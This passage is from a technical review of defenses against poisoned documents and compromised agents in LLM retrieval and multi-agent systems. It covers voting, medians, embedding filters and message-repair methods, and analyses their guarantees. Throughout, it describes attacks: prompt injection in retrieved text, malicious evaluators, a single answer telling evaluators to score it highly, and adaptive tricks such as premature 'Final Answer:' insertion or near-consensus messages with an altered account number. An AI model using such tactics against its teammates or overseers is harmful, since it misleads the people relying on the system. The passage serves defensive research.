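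This test is looser than equivalence, since a false detail that contradicts nothing also passes. Shen and colleagues reason that an attacker who wants a particular output, such as a recommendation for its own product, has to diverge from the other documents. That is plausible for product placement, but less plausible for a false warning about something the other documents never mention.

If the contradiction judge never errs and fewer than half of the documents are corrupted, the chosen set is exactly the benign documents. For a judge that sometimes errs, Shen and colleagues prove that the chance of selecting a corrupted document shrinks toward zero as the number of documents grows, provided that at most a fifth are corrupted and the judge's error rates are low enough. One condition is that the probability of reporting a false contradiction between two benign answers must be below 1/(2m),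 where m is the number of benign documents. That is about 6% for eight benign documents and 0.6% for 80, so the judge has to be more accurate for larger collections. The judge they use scores about 91% on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those scores don't translate directly into the error rates in the theorem, but they give little reason to assume the condition holds.

The theorem also assumes a limit on how often the judge misses a contradiction between a benign answer and a malicious one. The attacker has some control over this rate because it writes the text behind the malicious answer. ReliabilityRAG's certificate therefore holds only for content that doesn't fool the judge too often, whereas RobustRAG's holds for any content in the corrupted passages.

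In tests it was clearly more useful. With GPT-4o-mini and ten documents, it scored 80 on biographies without an attack, compared with 61 for RobustRAG's keyword version. With a prompt injection in the lowest-ranked document, it scored 79 and RobustRAG 61, while the undefended model fell from 81 to 10. The gap was smaller on RealtimeQA under the same attack, where it scored 76% and RobustRAG 70%. These results cover only particular attacks, and there are no certified scores to compare with RobustRAG's.

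Another option is to have each agent give a fixed label along with its free text. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* tests a protocol that can certify agreement on the label alone or on both the label and the reasons for it. The researchers prove that, for the same strength of guarantee, the stricter rule never certifies a case that the label-only rule misses. In their experiments, both rules certified the same tasks. The protection comes from counting labels, though a record of the reasons may be useful to an auditor.

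Even that count can go wrong. While auditing their own protocol, the researchers found a case in which eight honest agents voted five to three for "insufficient", and two compromised agents voted "support", tying the count at five each. The published tie-break rule favored "support", so the protocol issued a valid certificate for the honest minority's verdict. The researchers now require a lead of at least one vote.

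### From passages to teammates' messages

In principle, RobustRAG is easy to adapt from passages to messages. An agent reads each teammate's message in a separate call, writes a short response to each one and aggregates the responses. The proofs don't depend on where a text came from, but their conditions may not hold in a team, and the experiments with RobustRAG used only web passages.

Any count-based defense should count independent sources. RobustRAG's groups make it easy to put all messages from one sender together. Messages from agents that rely on the same web page also belong in one group, if the receiver can identify them.

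A planted web page usually does less damage than a compromised teammate. In RobustRAG's main experiments, the planted passage pushes out the lowest-ranked one, which is probably the least useful, whereas a compromised agent may replace the team's best-informed member. Xiang and colleagues also certify a harder case, which is a better guide for a team, where the attacker can replace any one of the ten passages. Mistral's certified accuracy on RealtimeQA then falls from 38% to 28% with keyword voting and from 37% to 23% with next-token voting.

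RobustRAG also needs most of the agents with relevant information to be honest, not just most of the team. Suppose ten teammates send messages: seven have nothing relevant to report, two give the right answer and one is compromised. Only three responses count, so the keyword threshold drops to 0.6 and every word from the compromised agent gets through. As with AME, this problem is worst in a team that divides up its work.

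Isolation also fails on questions whose answers depend on several messages. For example, one agent may report that the supplier is Hartmann, and another that Hartmann's account number ends in 4471. The reader needs both messages to know which account to pay, so both calls may return "I don't know". Larger groups help only if the two messages are in the same group, and a single corrupted message then spoils its whole group. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into steps and running RobustRAG on each, but they have not tested this. It would still require several agents to know each fact.

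ReliabilityRAG looks better suited to this because its final step reads the chosen documents together, but both halves of the Hartmann answer would be discarded before that step. In their experiments, Shen and colleagues first remove every document that yields "I don't know" on its own. ReliabilityRAG's use of rankings is also awkward for teams, which have no search engine to rank their members. A developer might rank agents by past reliability, but an attacker could then do more damage by targeting the most trusted one. In a version of ReliabilityRAG for 50 documents, which draws high-ranked documents more often, accuracy with Mistral on RealtimeQA stayed at 72% when the lowest-ranked document was corrupted and fell to 54% when the top one was.

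### When most of the team is corrupted

None of these guarantees hold once half of the sources are corrupted. *The Consensus Trap* (2026) proves that a vote on final answers can't do better. Suppose three agents say A and two say B. A rule that sees only this tally, and treats all agents and all answers alike, must give the same response whoever is corrupt. So if it usually picks the right answer when the two B agents are corrupt, it usually picks the wrong one when the three A agents are. The proof doesn't cover rules that look at the reasoning behind the answers, as the paper's own method does.

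In their method, five agents write one answer together, each adding at most 100 tokens before handing the text to the next. If the group is about to recommend a hotel with too few rooms, an honest agent can point this out, and the others have to continue from a text that includes the objection. The team writes five such texts and votes on their conclusions.

The researchers tested joint writing with five models on six sets of math, logic and tracking problems. Each corrupted agent received a private note expressing confidence in the same wrong answer. With three or four of the five agents corrupted, joint writing scored 25.1 percentage points higher on average than a vote on separate answers. With one or two corrupted, the difference was 0.1 points. In the most striking case, where Llama-3.3-70B tracked seven shuffled objects with three corrupted agents, accuracy rose from 0.8% to 89.1%.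 On the hardware where they compared the two methods, joint writing took about 10% longer than voting.

The researchers also tried a stronger attack than a note expressing confidence, a direct order to select the wrong answer. Averaged over their 30 pairings of model and benchmark, joint writing still beat the vote by about 29 points with three corrupted agents, but by only 9 with four, where joint writing's accuracy was usually below 30%. With two corrupted agents, which a vote handles well, joint writing did about 11 points worse, and in the worst pairing it scored 61% while the vote scored 99%. Replacing the vote with joint writing therefore gives a team some protection against a corrupted majority but loses some against a corrupted minority.

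*The Consensus Trap* backs the method with a theorem about average progress. Let R be the minimum expected improvement to the text from an honest turn, and D the maximum expected damage from a corrupted one. With two honest agents and three corrupted ones, the text is expected to improve over a full round if 2R > 3D. The arithmetic is sound, but the result depends on how small D is. The researchers assume that a corrupted agent stays constrained by the reasoning already in the text. That may be true of an ordinary model that has received a misleading note, but it need not be true of a model that an attacker controls. The theorem is therefore not a certificate in the sense of AME or RobustRAG.

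They also measured the effect on 32 algebra questions. After each turn, a copy of the model without the misleading note scored the correct answer against the planted one. The odds in favor of the correct answer grew by a factor of about 1.8 per round on average, but rose in only 57% of rounds. When the scoring model also had the note, the average gain was close to zero. A separate test of whether honest text restrains the corrupted agent that follows was inconclusive, and its estimate was in the direction of less restraint, not more.

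The researchers leave attackers who adapt to the method for future work. Such an attacker could exploit the stopping rule in the algebra experiment, where writing stopped as soon as the text contained the phrase "Final Answer:". The texts averaged about 25 turns, and every agent had spoken by the fifth. A single compromised agent could use its first turn to write that phrase and a wrong answer, ending most of the texts before its honest teammates had finished reasoning.

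## Median-style aggregation: actions, scores and text embeddings

A median needs only numbers that a program can sort, while a vote needs messages that match exactly. Suppose five vehicles advise a sixth on its speed. Four benign vehicles recommend 40, 45, 50 and 55 miles per hour, and a compromised one recommends 500. The mean is 138, but the median, the middle value after sorting, is 50. If the compromised vehicle sends 5,000 instead, the mean rises to 1,038 and the median stays at 50.

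The attacker can still move the median anywhere from 45 to 50, but not outside that range. A false 0 would lower it to 45, and a false 47 would make it 47. If two of the five values are false, the median still lies between the lowest and highest of the three honest ones, but if three are false, the attackers can set it to any value.

### A certificate for continuous actions

AME relies on this when an action is a list of numbers, and takes the median of each number separately over all k-samples. Sun and colleagues prove a guarantee for the case where more than half of the k-samples are clean:

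(N − 1 − C choose k) > ½ · (N − 1 choose k)

Each number in the final action then lies between the smallest and largest values the policy produces for it from benign k-samples. If the median were larger than every benign value, more than half of all the values would lie below it, which is impossible. The median can't be smaller than every benign value for the same reason.

The condition depends only on the team size, the number of corrupted messages and k, so a developer can check it before deployment, whereas the certificate for a vote depends on how the votes are split at each step. But the median's guarantee is weaker, because the median may be an action that no clean sample supports.

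The messages can be text, as long as the output is a number. Sun and colleagues give the example of a seller who sets a price using market reports. Given nine written reports, a language model could suggest a price from each possible pair. If two reports are false, most pairs still contain no false report, so the median price lies within the range of prices suggested from those pairs, whatever the false reports contain. This guarantee is weak if those prices vary widely, for example from $20 to $80.

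### When the middle is unsafe

Sun and colleagues expect that a value between two safe ones will usually be safe too, though they acknowledge exceptions. If 40 and 50 miles per hour are both safe, for example, 45 should be as well. But suppose a drone is flying toward a tower. Two benign messages lead it to steer 20 degrees left, two lead it to steer 20 degrees right, and the attacker's message leads it to go straight on. The median is zero, so the drone hits the tower. Filtering out extreme values would not help, because the attacker's value is the least extreme of the five.

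If an action is a single number and the safe values form an unbroken interval, any value between two safe ones is also safe. That condition is not enough for a list of numbers, because AME can combine parts of different actions. Suppose a shop has room for ten crates. Two benign messages each lead it to order ten crates of apples and no pears, and two others lead it to order ten of pears and no apples. If the attacker's message leads to ten of each, both medians are ten and the shop orders 20 crates. The certificate implies safety only if every combination of values within the certified ranges is safe, for example if each fruit has its own space for ten crates.

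Sun and colleagues also bound the effect on long-term reward:

reward under attack ≥ clean reward − (ε_R + γ · V_max · ε_P) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_R is the largest difference in immediate reward between two actions in the certified range, and ε_P is the largest difference in the probabilities of what happens next. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count, and V_max is the largest possible total reward. If each step earns between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, V_max is 100. With ε_R and ε_P both at 0.01, the formula subtracts all 100 and guarantees nothing. For long tasks, the bound is useful only if the benign actions nearly agree or the differences between them have little effect.

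A geometric median treats each vector as a whole. It is the point with the smallest total straight-line distance to all the vectors. Each vector pulls on this point with equal strength, however far away it is, so a distant vector can't drag it along as it would drag a mean. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L₀, L₁)-Smoothness* (2026) proves a limit on the damage. If B of n vectors are corrupt, the distance from the geometric median to the mean of the honest vectors is at most

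2 · (1 + B / (n − 2B))

times the honest vectors' average distance from that mean. The factor is 2.8 for two corrupt vectors out of nine, and 10 for four. A corrupted minority therefore can't move the point arbitrarily far, but a large minority may move it a long way if the honest vectors are spread out. In the shop example, the geometric median is about 6.3 crates of each fruit, which is still too many.

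### Taking the median of scores

Since text can't be sorted, some systems have language models score each answer and then aggregate the scores. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo and Park, 2025) presents one such system, DecentLLMs. Worker agents write answers, and evaluator agents give each answer five scores from 0 to 20, for qualities such as factual accuracy and logical consistency. DecentLLMs takes the geometric median of the evaluators' score vectors for each answer, then returns the answer with the highest aggregated score word for word.

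Jo and Park show the scores from one run with ten workers and nine evaluators, including one malicious agent in each group. The malicious evaluator gave 100 points to the malicious worker and 0 to everyone else. The malicious worker's answer still came last, with 28.5 points, and a correct answer won with 88.2. But an honest worker's wrong answer scored 83.0, higher than two correct answers, which scored 80.4 and 55.6.

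An attacker could do better by promoting that honest mistake. If the malicious evaluator had given that wrong answer 100 points and all others 0, it would have won by 85 to 84 under an ordinary median of the total scores in the published table. DecentLLMs uses a more complex calculation, but the example shows that an attacker needs little influence when the honest scores are close.

On 100 difficult multiple-choice questions, DecentLLMs scored 71%, compared with 64% and 50% for two methods in which agents vote on a leader's proposal. However, Jo and Park simulated those methods by assuming that the leader proposed an answer about a third or halfway down the quality ranking. The comparison mainly shows the advantage of picking the best answer over a mediocre one, and is little evidence for or against the geometric median.

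They also added malicious evaluators to a group of eight honest ones. The correct answer won until there were seven malicious evaluators, when the malicious worker's answer won instead. The attackers were still a minority, but with seven of the 15 vectors corrupt, the factor in the bound is 16, which allows almost any score. If the honest scores were those in the table, an ordinary median of the total scores would have resisted this attack. Honest evaluators gave the winner at least 66 points and the malicious answer at most 39, so seven false scores could not have reversed the order of the two medians.

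Counting only the malicious evaluators understates the threat when an attacker can also influence the honest ones. In DecentLLMs, each evaluator reads all the workers' answers in one prompt, so a single malicious answer could tell every evaluator to give it full marks and mark the others down. This might corrupt all nine score vectors even though only one worker is malicious. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt would protect the scores of the other answers, but not that of the malicious one. The malicious workers in the experiments only inserted advertisements and changed numbers at random, which Jo and Park note evaluators could easily recognize.

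*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) also applies medians to evaluators' scores, as well as trimmed means, which drop the highest and lowest values before averaging. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* criticizes DecentLLMs as brittle when scores vary widely, and lets each agent do its own trimming. Each agent scores its neighbors' answers and its own, discards up to F of the lowest-scoring answers that fall below its own score, and revises its answer using the rest. If at most F neighbors are unreliable, every remaining answer scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent.

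That guarantee applies to scores, so its value depends on the agent's judgment. In a fully connected team of seven, with one attacker and two weak but honest agents, a majority vote after the revisions under the new protocol was right on 74% of 500 math problems. A rival method that trusts agents' self-reported confidence reached 47%. However, the attacker sent a weak model's answers and claimed full confidence in them, an attack that targets the rival method. The new protocol ignores such claims, so the experiment doesn't show how well it handles an answer written to earn a high score.

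### Asking agents to agree on a number

A median protects a team only if something computes it, even when the messages contain numbers. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave each honest agent a starting number from 0 to 50 and asked the group to settle on one. In each round, every agent proposed a number with a written justification, then voted on whether to stop. The game ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeded if all honest agents held the same number and it was one of their starting numbers. No agent had any reason to prefer a particular number.

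In 600 runs without malicious agents, the groups succeeded 41.6% of the time. The success rate was 67.4% with Qwen3-14B and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of 16. Mentioning in the prompt that malicious agents might exist reduced Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

The researchers then added malicious agents to eight honest ones running the larger model. A single malicious agent made the success rate collapse. Most failed runs reached the time limit without agreement, and the honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number. The experiment covers one attack strategy and two fairly small models, with 25 runs per setup, so stronger models may do better.

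Honest agents have instructions to look at what most others propose and choose a value that helps the group agree, but no formula for doing so. A theorem about medians applies only to agents that compute the median, so it doesn't cover an agent that reads nine justifications and picks a number it finds sensible. In *A Lightweight Approach for State Machine Replication* (2025), by contrast, the rule is part of the software. Each server asks six random peers for their values and adopts the median if at least three reply, and otherwise stays undecided.

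The same approach would solve most of the problem in the number game. Malicious agents there have to send everyone the same message, so each agent's software could collect the nine numbers and compute the same median after one round. The median would lie within the range of the honest numbers, but it might still be the attacker's number, which Berdoz and colleagues would count as a failure. No rule can exclude this possibility when all nine numbers differ, because any of them could be the attacker's.

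### The smallest ball that holds a majority

PRA-RAG, Tan and colleagues' method, applies a majority rule to text embeddings. It fetches K texts, forms every possible subset of n texts and joins the embeddings in each subset into one long vector. It measures the distance between two of these vectors as the angle between them, then looks for the smallest ball (all vectors within a certain angle of a center) that contains more than half of the subset vectors.

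Suppose an attacker replaces up to ε of the texts, and the center moves from c to c′. The bound on this movement takes four steps:

1. Choose a radius R large enough that the ball around c still contains more than half of the subset vectors after any such attack.
2. The ball around c′ is the smallest one that contains more than half of them, so its radius is at most R.
3. Two majorities of the same collection overlap, so some vector w lies in both balls.
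4. The angle from c to c′ is at most the angle from c to w plus the angle from w to c′, and therefore at most 2R.

Finding the exact center takes too much computation, so PRA-RAG considers only the vectors in the subset as centers. This can double the radius of the ball, because two vectors in the best ball may be up to twice its radius apart. The bound then becomes R + 2R = 3R.

An agent can also apply the argument in reverse, starting from the texts it received and bounding how far the center would move if up to ε of them were different. This bound requires no clean reference message, so it covers a compromised agent as well as an interceptor.

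The proof requires a majority of the subsets to be clean, as the continuous version of AME does. In the main experiments, K is 8 and n is 3, which gives 56 subsets. One poisoned text leaves 35 of them clean, which is a majority, but two leave only 20. The radius calculation also fails with two poisoned texts. After the attack, the ball still has to contain 29 of the 56 vectors. With one poisoned text, the attacker can change 21 vectors, so the ball has to contain 50 before the attack. With two, the attacker can change 36, so the ball would have to contain 65 vectors, which is more than there are.

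| Texts (K) | Texts per subset (n) | Poisoned texts | All subsets | Clean subsets | Clean majority? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 56 | 35 | Yes |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 56 | 20 | No |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 28 | 15 | Yes |
| 20 | 3 | 4 | 1,140 | 560 | No |

Tan and colleagues describe their main setting as 20% poisoning, but they poison only one of the eight texts because 1.6 is rounded down. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the attack succeeded 46% of the time without a defense and 1% with PRA-RAG, which answered 62% of questions correctly under attack. RobustRAG's keyword version allowed more successful attacks (9%) but answered slightly more questions correctly (66%). The difference in accuracy was larger on HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from several texts. There, attacks succeeded 3% of the time with PRA-RAG and 24% with RobustRAG, but PRA-RAG answered only 37% of questions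 correctly, compared with 56% for RobustRAG.

In another test with 20 texts, 20% of them poisoned, attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, but clean subsets were not in the majority, so the theorem doesn't explain this result. With eight texts, PRA-RAG took about 6 seconds per question, compared with 27 for RobustRAG. With 16 texts, it took 68 seconds, but using 200 random subsets reduced this to about 11.

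The certified angles were large. For Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, the average bound was 1.23 radians, or about 70 degrees, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of only 0.33. For Vicuna-7B on HotpotQA, the average bound reached 134 degrees under one attack, so the new center could point away from the old one. The bound also covers only the choice of subset, not the next step, in which PRA-RAG averages the embeddings of the texts in that subset and gives more weight to those that resemble the question.

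### Does the method assume that poison stands apart?

In the main text, Tan and colleagues write that they don't assume strict separability (a clear gap between clean and poisoned texts in embedding space) and that certification holds even when the embeddings are very close. But in the appendix they introduce a separability assumption: more than half of the subset vectors are clean and lie in one ball, and every subset with a poisoned text lies outside that ball by some margin. They write that no geometric method can guarantee a clean selection without this margin.

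The two passages are compatible only if they refer to different guarantees. The bound on the center's movement uses a majority count and the triangle inequality, so it needs no gap, but it allows the chosen subset to contain a poisoned text. Guaranteeing that the subset is clean does need the gap. A poisoned text that closely resembles the honest ones is hard to exclude and can even make the certified angle smaller. The main text's claim is therefore right about how far the result can move, but would be wrong as a claim about removing the poison.

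Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) state the same requirement in *RAGSentinel*. Their method measures how each document changes the internal state of a separate encoder model that has read the question. It subtracts the average change, takes the geometric median of the remaining vectors and scores each document by its closeness to that median and to its nearest neighbors. It then passes the best-scoring documents, at most half of the total, to the language model in full. The method provably selects only clean documents if the honest vectors cluster tightly and every poisoned one is far enough from every honest one. Quan and colleagues note that the vectors of false documents don't always lie this far from the honest ones.

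The clustering condition is strict. After the subtraction, all the vectors sum to zero, so with nine honest documents and one poisoned one, the mean of the honest vectors is only one-ninth as long as the poisoned vector. The theorem then requires the distance between any two honest vectors to be less than about 9% of the poisoned vector's length. Ordinary documents on the same question may often differ by more than that.

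RAGSentinel cut attack success on Natural Questions with Mistral-7B from 40% to 4%. Replacing the geometric median with a mean weakened the defense more than any other change to the method. Attackers who knew the procedure but had no access to the encoder raised their success rate on HotpotQA from 8% to 11%. Quan and colleagues did not test attackers who can query the encoder, although their default encoder is a public model. Once four or more of the ten documents were poisoned, the attacker's answer became more common than the right one, even though four is still a minority.

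### Averages, medoids and honest outliers

Not every point in embedding space corresponds to a sentence. If one agent proposes paying a supplier on Monday and another proposes waiting for an audit, the average of the two proposals' embeddings may match no sentence, or may lie near a vague remark about payments that neither agent made. If the next agent accepts only text, a model also has to turn the average back into words. For closed models such as GPT-3.5, Tan and colleagues used Llama3-8B to do this. In *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* (2025), a language model instead writes a compromise between two sentences. Theorems about medians don't cover the new text that a model writes in either case.

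Averaging can still be useful. Tan and colleagues compared it with a version of PRA-RAG that passes on the selected texts in full. With Mistral-7B on Natural Questions, averaging reduced attack success from 9% to 1% and raised accuracy from 47% to 62%. With Vicuna-7B on MS-MARCO, it reduced attack success from 2% to 1% but lowered accuracy from 71% to 68%. Averaging probably dilutes poisoned texts that get through selection, but it may also blur details that the model needs.

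The medoid of a set of messages is the message with the smallest total distance to the others. An agent sent that message, so it is readable and has a known sender. A medoid is therefore better than an average for commands, code or payment details, where a mixture of two valid messages may be useless.

But the attacker may have sent the medoid. Suppose four honest embeddings lie in a plane at angles of 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, and the attacker writes a message at 15 degrees. Its total distance to the others is 40 degrees, while the best honest message has a total of 45, so the attacker's message is the medoid. The attacker could write such a message by copying what most agents are saying and changing one digit of an account number. A bound on the angle would still hold, even though the message would send money to the wrong account.

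Like a vote, a medoid can exclude an honest agent who alone knows an important fact. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies specialist agents that exchange internal states instead of text, points out that such knowledge can make an agent an outlier. Suppose eight agents recommend paying the supplier, and the ninth has read a notice that fraudsters have taken over the supplier's account. The ninth message is the farthest from the rest, so the medoid would be one of the eight recommendations to pay.

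## Detecting and reconstructing corrupted messages: from R-MACRL to text filters

Votes and medians limit the influence of a corrupted message without identifying it. A filter tries to identify the corrupted messages and then remove, discount or repair them. If only one agent knows an important fact, removing its message would lose that fact. Repairing the message might preserve it, but requires estimating what an honest sender would have said.

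### Learning to undo an attack

*Mis-spoke or mis-lead* (Xue, Qiu and colleagues, 2022) presents a filter that repairs vector messages exchanged by reinforcement-learning agents. The filter sits between senders and receivers and consists of two neural networks, an anomaly detector and a reconstructor. The detector estimates the probability that each message needs repair, and the filter randomly selects messages to repair according to these probabilities. The reconstructor replaces each selected message with an estimate of the original.

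The researchers train the filter in simulation. The malicious agent first computes the message it would normally send, m_out, and an attack network then changes it to m_adv. The attack network learns to reduce the team's reward, with a penalty for moving far from m_out. Every corrupted message therefore comes with its clean original, and the reconstructor g learns to minimize

‖m_out − g(m_adv)‖²

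The reconstructor also trains on unattacked messages, which it should return unchanged, so that false alarms do little harm. The detector learns from the team's reward and from labels marking attacked messages.

Suppose a message is a single number, and the attacker always replaces it with the average of the true value and 30, so a true 10 arrives as 20. After enough examples, the reconstructor can learn to double the received value and subtract 30, which recovers the 10. But if the attacker starts averaging with −10 instead, the true 10 arrives as 0 and the reconstructor turns it into −30, which is further from the true value than the corrupted message was.

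If the attacker replaces the message completely, nothing of the original is left to recover, so the guess with the smallest expected squared error is the average of the honest messages that could have been there. If honest agents send 10 half of the time and 30 the other half, this guess is 20, which no honest agent sends.

### How well the filter worked

Xue and colleagues tested the filter on Traffic Junction, a simulation in which cars have to cross without colliding. In the easy version, agents using TarMAC succeeded 99.9% of the time. One malicious agent reduced this to 87.2%, and the filter raised it to 96.4%. In the hard version, the three rates were 94.9%, 88.8% and 93.2%, but the last two have error margins of seven to eight points, so the recovery is uncertain.

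The researchers also tested CommNet agents that hunt prey together on a grid. The attack cut the team's return (its total reward) by 40% when failed catches carried no penalty and by 33% when they were penalized. The filter restored the return to near its original level. Both parts of the filter were necessary, since the defense worked poorly when the researchers replaced either the reconstructor with a random message generator or the detector with a random choice of sender.

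In these tests the attacker stayed fixed while the filter learned. The researchers then froze the CommNet filter and let the attacker learn again. The return fell by about 30% in the task without a penalty and 20% in the task with one.

The full method, R-MACRL, therefore treats attack and defense as a game. It keeps a collection of attackers and a collection of filters, and measures the team's average reward for every pairing. From these results it computes an equilibrium, a mix of attackers and a mix of filters such that neither side would gain by changing its mix. It then trains a new attacker against the current filters and a new filter against the current attackers, adds both to the collections, and repeats.

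The filters trained this way outperformed a single filter in all six tasks with one attacker. In the two CommNet tasks, the expected return was about 2% and 11% higher. But the equilibrium only accounts for attackers found during training. R-MACRL has no certificate, and a new kind of attack could still defeat it.

### Checking messages against other evidence

Yu and colleagues consider reconstruction impractical. A useful message contains information the receiver lacks, so if an attacker replaces the whole message, the receiver may have nothing from which to rebuild it. Their defense, ADMAC, compares each message with the receiver's own observations and memory. If a teammate reports that the target is at coordinates (1,1), but the receiver has already searched there and found nothing, the receiver has little reason to trust the report.

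ADMAC keeps the effect of each message separate. The agent first scores every possible action using only its own observations. Each message then raises or lowers those scores by an amount that is multiplied by a reliability weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the agent's own scores are 0 for going to (1,1) and 1 for searching elsewhere, and the message adds 3 to the first before weighting. ADMAC converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the score. The probability that the agent goes to (1,1) is 88% with a weight of 1 and 33% with a weight of 0.1.

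To train the weights, Yu and colleagues label a message reliable if it favors the action the agent would most likely choose without an attack. Either label can therefore apply to an honest or a corrupted message. ADMAC had the best overall results of the four methods they compared, but they acknowledge that it becomes less robust when messages carry unique information. The receiver then has little to check them against.

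*Gaussian Process Based Message Filtering for Robust Multi-Agent Cooperation* (Mitchell, Blumenkamp and Prorok, 2020) presents a filter that looks for contradictions between agents' messages. Agents close to each other see similar things, so their honest reports should be related. The filter learns this relation as a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here describes how strongly two reports should correlate given the agents' positions. Learning it requires only honest observations, not examples of attacks.

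For each message, the filter compares three explanations. The message may be true and fit the reports from nearby agents. It may be a plausible lie, which describes a scene that could exist but is unrelated to the sender's surroundings. Or it may be an implausible lie, which resembles no ordinary scene. The filter then weights each message by the probability that its sender is truthful.

In one experiment, six agents each saw a small patch of a picture and had to decide together whether it showed an airplane or a car. One agent could be an attacker. The table shows how the honest agents' accuracy varied with what the attacker knew.

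| Attacker | Accuracy without filter | Accuracy with filter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 76.2% |
| Faulty, with no goal | 74.2% | 74.6% |
| Unaware of any filter | 50.2% | 75.2% |
| Suspects a filter and imitates the normal range of messages | 54.9% | 73.5% |
| Knows the filter exactly | Not tested separately | 63.5% |

The filter's assumed maximum number of attackers also needs to be realistic. With two attackers in a team of eight, accuracy was 74.8% when the filter allowed for two, but 57.8% when it allowed for one.

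A second experiment, in which six agents explored a map, also tested taking the median of the messages. Even without an attacker, the median reduced the area covered by an early checkpoint from 71% to 51%, while the Gaussian-process filter left it at 70%. A selfish agent that misled the others reduced coverage to 45% with no defense. With the filter, coverage was 65% if this agent didn't know about the filter and 57% if it did.

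Mitchell and colleagues point out that no filter can catch every attacker while leaving honest messages almost untouched, because a capable attacker can make its messages arbitrarily similar to honest ones. They suggest judging a filter by how much damage the strongest attack that gets past it can do.

Neither ADMAC nor the Gaussian-process filter needs the original message, so the general approach is useful for text. For example, a language-model agent that has already searched a folder can doubt a teammate's claim about what is in it. But the calculations are harder to transfer. Writing "reliability 0.1" next to a message in a prompt doesn't multiply the message's effect by 0.1. For multiple-choice questions, an agent could keep ADMAC's formula by running the model on each message separately and weighting the resulting scores. A text version of the Gaussian-process filter would have to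 predict how closely two honest reports should agree when the agents writing them have read overlapping documents.

### GUARDIAN: scoring messages in a debate

*GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) uses reconstruction to detect suspicious text. It represents a debate as a graph in which each response is a node, linked to the later responses of agents that read it. BERT, an older language model, turns every response into an embedding. An encoder compresses the embeddings and links from all rounds so far. One decoder tries to reproduce the latest round's embeddings from this compressed version, and another tries to reproduce that round's links.

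Compression preserves common patterns best, so unusual responses should be harder to reconstruct. If x is the embedding of a response and x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction of it, the error is ‖x − x̂‖². GUARDIAN combines this error with the error in reconstructing the links to score each agent, then removes the agent with the highest score and lets the rest continue.

This formula looks like the one for the reconstructor in R-MACRL, which learns to produce the clean original of an attacked message. GUARDIAN's decoder instead learns to reproduce the message that arrived, whether or not it is honest, so the error measures how unusual the message is, not how false. *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail* (Zhang, Zheng and Chen, 2026) points out that such filters assume malicious and benign messages are separated in embedding space. GUARDIAN can remove a message but can't repair it, because its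 decoder outputs an embedding rather than a sentence.

Zhou and colleagues mostly tested teams of four with one malicious agent. With GPT-4o, GUARDIAN raised accuracy from 70.2% to 81.5% on MMLU exam questions and from 45.2% to 72.1% on competition math. But DyLAN, which selects useful agents and was not designed as a defense, reached 80.1% on MMLU and 70.3% on math. Most of the improvement over an ordinary debate may therefore come from dropping weak contributors, whether or not they are malicious.

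In tests with a malicious agent and GPT-3.5, the response that GUARDIAN singled out was faulty 72% to 93% of the time, depending on the task, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. Zhou and colleagues also prove limits on how much information passes between agents and between rounds, but these don't limit the harm a false message can do.

### STAR: rewriting sentences

STAR, the system in *Defending LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems Against Cooperative Attacks with Sentence-Level Rectification*, repairs messages as text. After each round, it splits every response into sentences and passes them to a language model for verification. The model labels each sentence factually correct or incorrect, gives a confidence score from 0 to 1, and corrects the sentences it labels incorrect. It receives the question and the sentences, but no outside evidence.

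STAR adds up the confidence values of the sentences that the verifier marks as false. If the total is above 0.3, STAR inserts the corrections into the response and excludes the agent from the final vote. In one example, the question is why a heavy metal band needed electricity at a stadium. The correct answer is "concert", but the attacker argues for "building". The verifier accepts the attacker's first two sentences, in which the building needs power for the show. It marks the third as false because that sentence gives the building's reliance on electricity as the fundamental reason. The verifier's confidence is only 0.4, just above the threshold, so STAR replaces the sentence with one in which the band needs power for its instruments and sound system.

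The low threshold also makes false alarms easy. If the verifier marks two correct sentences as false, each with a confidence of 0.2, that is enough to exclude an honest agent. Longer messages give the verifier more chances to make such mistakes.

The researchers tested teams of five with two malicious agents, using three models and 400 questions from each of three datasets. Averaged over all settings and two kinds of attack, accuracy was 33% without a defense and 70% with STAR. Excluding suspicious agents from the vote without correcting their messages gave 45%, while correcting messages without excluding agents gave 64%, so most of the benefit came from the corrections. STAR used about twice as many tokens as an undefended team.

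These are large gains, but they don't show that STAR recovers what honest agents would have said. The verifier sees the question, so it can write its own answer into the discussion. The researchers compared STAR with four other defenses but not with the verifier answering alone, so the verifier's knowledge of the answers may explain much of the gain. They also report that STAR caught more than 70% of malicious agents in every setting, but this figure doesn't count the honest agents it wrongly flagged.

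G-Safeguard, which removes suspicious agents instead of correcting them, did better than STAR in three of the six settings on logic questions. One possible reason is that every sentence in an argument can be true even if the conclusion doesn't follow.

### Which message should the repair restore?

Suppose four agents maintain a website and have to decide whether to delete an old database. A compromised agent writes, "The backup finished at 2:10, so we can delete the old database." The sentence is fluent but false, because the backup failed. A verifier without access to the server can't know this. It may know that administrators should test backups and rewrite the sentence as "The backup finished at 2:10, but we should test it before deleting the old database." The new sentence gives better advice but still falsely claims that the backup finished.

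An honest agent in the same position might have written any of these messages:

- "The backup failed at 2:10, so keep the old database."
- "The backup stopped halfway. I'm starting it again."
- "I can't open the backup log."
- "The dashboard says the backup finished, but I haven't checked the log."

The false sentence doesn't show which of them to restore, and choosing one that sounds reasonable isn't enough because they lead to different next steps.

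For numeric messages, squared error decreases as an estimate gets closer to the original. Sentences have no direct equivalent. We could measure the error between their embeddings, but "the backup finished" and "the backup failed" could have similar embeddings.

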